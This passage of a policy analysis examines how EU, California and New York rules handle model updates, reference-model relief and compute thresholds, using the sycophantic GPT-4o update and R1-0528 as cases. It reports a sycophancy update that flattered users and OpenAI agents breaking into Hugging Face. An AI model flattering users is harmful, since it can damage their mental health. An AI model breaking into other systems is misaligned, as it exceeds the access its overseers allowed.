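When a company deliberately makes a material change, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before release. The code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Cursor could release more than 130 versions in that time. A company could release updates that often under these rules only if nearly all of them were immaterial and it could show why.

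The AI Office does not have to approve the update. The company sends it the revised report within five business days of approving the report internally, and the report may arrive after the release. A company acting in good faith can delay the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version immediately. The company publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so even a company that follows the code may tell its users very little.

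The initial report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. Unlike an FDA change control plan, this description does not have to set a pass mark for each future change.

### When one model can vouch for another

The code requires less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases large, medium and small models together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has much less to do for those. For example, it doesn't need to use independent external evaluators or publish a summary of the report.

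To qualify for a particular risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

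If version 2 can qualify by comparison with version 1 and then serve as the reference for version 3, small gains could add up over a series of updates, as happens with bio-creep in drug trials.

Under the code, a reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model that used the relief has skipped parts of that process, so version 3 should have to use version 1 as its reference model. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the full assessment it skipped. This supports the same reading, because the drafters evidently regarded those parts as unfinished.

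This is an inference, because the code doesn't explicitly ban chaining. A company could argue that version 2 completed the full process in the form the code required of it, and that its report reached the AI Office. I think that argument is weaker, but the Commission could settle the matter in one sentence.

The code also makes an exception for models that were on the market before it came out on 10 July 2025. Such a model can serve as a reference without a full assessment if the company knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. R1-0528 came out six weeks before the code. Its poor result in the US government's jailbreak test ought to count as such a reason, but the code sets no refusal rate that a reference model must reach.

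The benchmark condition, like Anthropic's rule on analyses between reports, is less strict for a company's weaker models, because they can improve a great deal and still score below its best model.

### The one-third rule for other companies

The EU also has a numerical threshold for modifications, but it applies only when someone other than the original developer makes them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick concludes from the guidelines that development by the original provider is "never a new model".

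If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. Its documentation duties then cover only what it changed. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk.

This rule is meant for products like Composer 2.5, which Cursor built by further training a Chinese open-weight model. The guidelines do not specify whether a company that keeps retraining a model must add its updates together. Seventeen updates of 2 per cent each would exceed the threshold if added together, but no number of them would if each were counted separately.

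The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold of a third of the original compute as high, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. This protects small businesses from heavy paperwork, but a company could remove a model's refusals with far less compute. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, and the Commission may revise it.

### What is enforceable in December 2026

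| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| AI Act, models on the EU market since 2 August 2025 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission; up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, models on the EU market earlier | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply | None yet for these duties |
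| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Helps to show compliance with the Act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | None yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors due by 31 December |

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to take a model off the market, and impose fines. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead even though the EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that those delays concern high-risk AI systems.

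According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The requests show that enforcement has begun, but they are not findings that anyone broke the law.

The office also has limited resources, with only 36 staff in its evaluation unit shortly before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It still depends heavily on what developers tell it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The office has since opened channels for complaints and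 whistleblowers, which could help it learn about changes that developers have not reported.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law. The act does not require developers to report an update released this month. If the final rules treat modified models as SB 53 does, New York will also have to decide what counts as "substantially" modified.

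The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. None of these deadlines concerns when an updated model needs new tests. If the January standards require companies to keep a record of updates, auditors could check the ones that a company had judged too small to report.

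### The sycophancy update and R1-0528 under today's rules

The EU's duties on systemic risk would not yet apply to these two updates if OpenAI and DeepSeek released them today. Both GPT-4o and R1 were on the market before August 2025, and the Commission's guidelines extend the 2027 deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer can therefore update such a model until August 2027 before these duties apply, but a model first released in September 2025 has no grace period.

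R1 is probably too small for both laws' compute thresholds as well. The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters, $P$, times the number of training tokens, $D$. DeepSeek has reported 14.8 trillion tokens for R1's base model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so

$$C \approx 6PD = 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

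That is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Post-training adds to the total, but DeepSeek would have needed to add about twice that amount of compute to reach even the EU threshold. The Commission could still designate R1 as a model with systemic risk because of its capabilities. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so outsiders can't be sure whether SB 53 would cover it.

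The following table shows what would happen if a large developer made the same changes today to a model that both laws clearly covered. This assumes that the developer has signed the EU code and first released the model in 2026.

| | An update like the sycophantic GPT-4o | An upgrade like R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| California: is a report due? | Probably not | Very probably |
| California: when and to whom? | If due, by launch, to the public | By launch, to the public |
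| EU: is an updated report due? | Probably not before launch; perhaps afterwards | Yes, almost certainly |
| EU: when and to whom? | Within a reasonable time, then to the AI Office | Finished before launch; to the AI Office within five business days of internal approval |

The deadlines and recipients come directly from the rules. Whether each change would count as substantial or material is an inference.

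The R1 upgrade is the easier case because DeepSeek used further post-training, which the EU code gives as an example of how a model can change materially, and the gains were large. Without new tests of dangerous skills, the company would find it hard to argue that its earlier safety assessment still held. In California, calling the upgrade "minor" would help only if the company's published definition supported that label. The real DeepSeek was not among the EU code's first signatories, so if one of its models came under the EU's AI Act, it might have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

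The sycophancy update is a harder case. OpenAI described it as subtle, and even a report under SB 53 could have left out its known fault, which had nothing to do with the catastrophes the law covers.

The EU's rules are broader. The code lists public mental health among the risks that companies should consider, and it covers a model's behavioural tendencies as well as its skills. Before launch, however, OpenAI's tests looked good and only a few expert testers felt something was off, so the company probably would not have had reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case had failed. It would have had stronger grounds after launch, but it withdrew the update within days. Even if OpenAI had approved an updated report on launch day, a Thursday, the AI Office might not have received it until the following Thursday, two days after the rollback.

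The EU's rules on incidents might have mattered more. A signatory that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental or physical health must report it to the AI Office within 15 days, or 10 if the person died. California's 15-day rule covers a much narrower set of events. The EU duty applies whether or not the model has just changed, so it could have covered GG, the milder version that OpenAI restored. But the duty begins only when the company learns of the harm, and in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.
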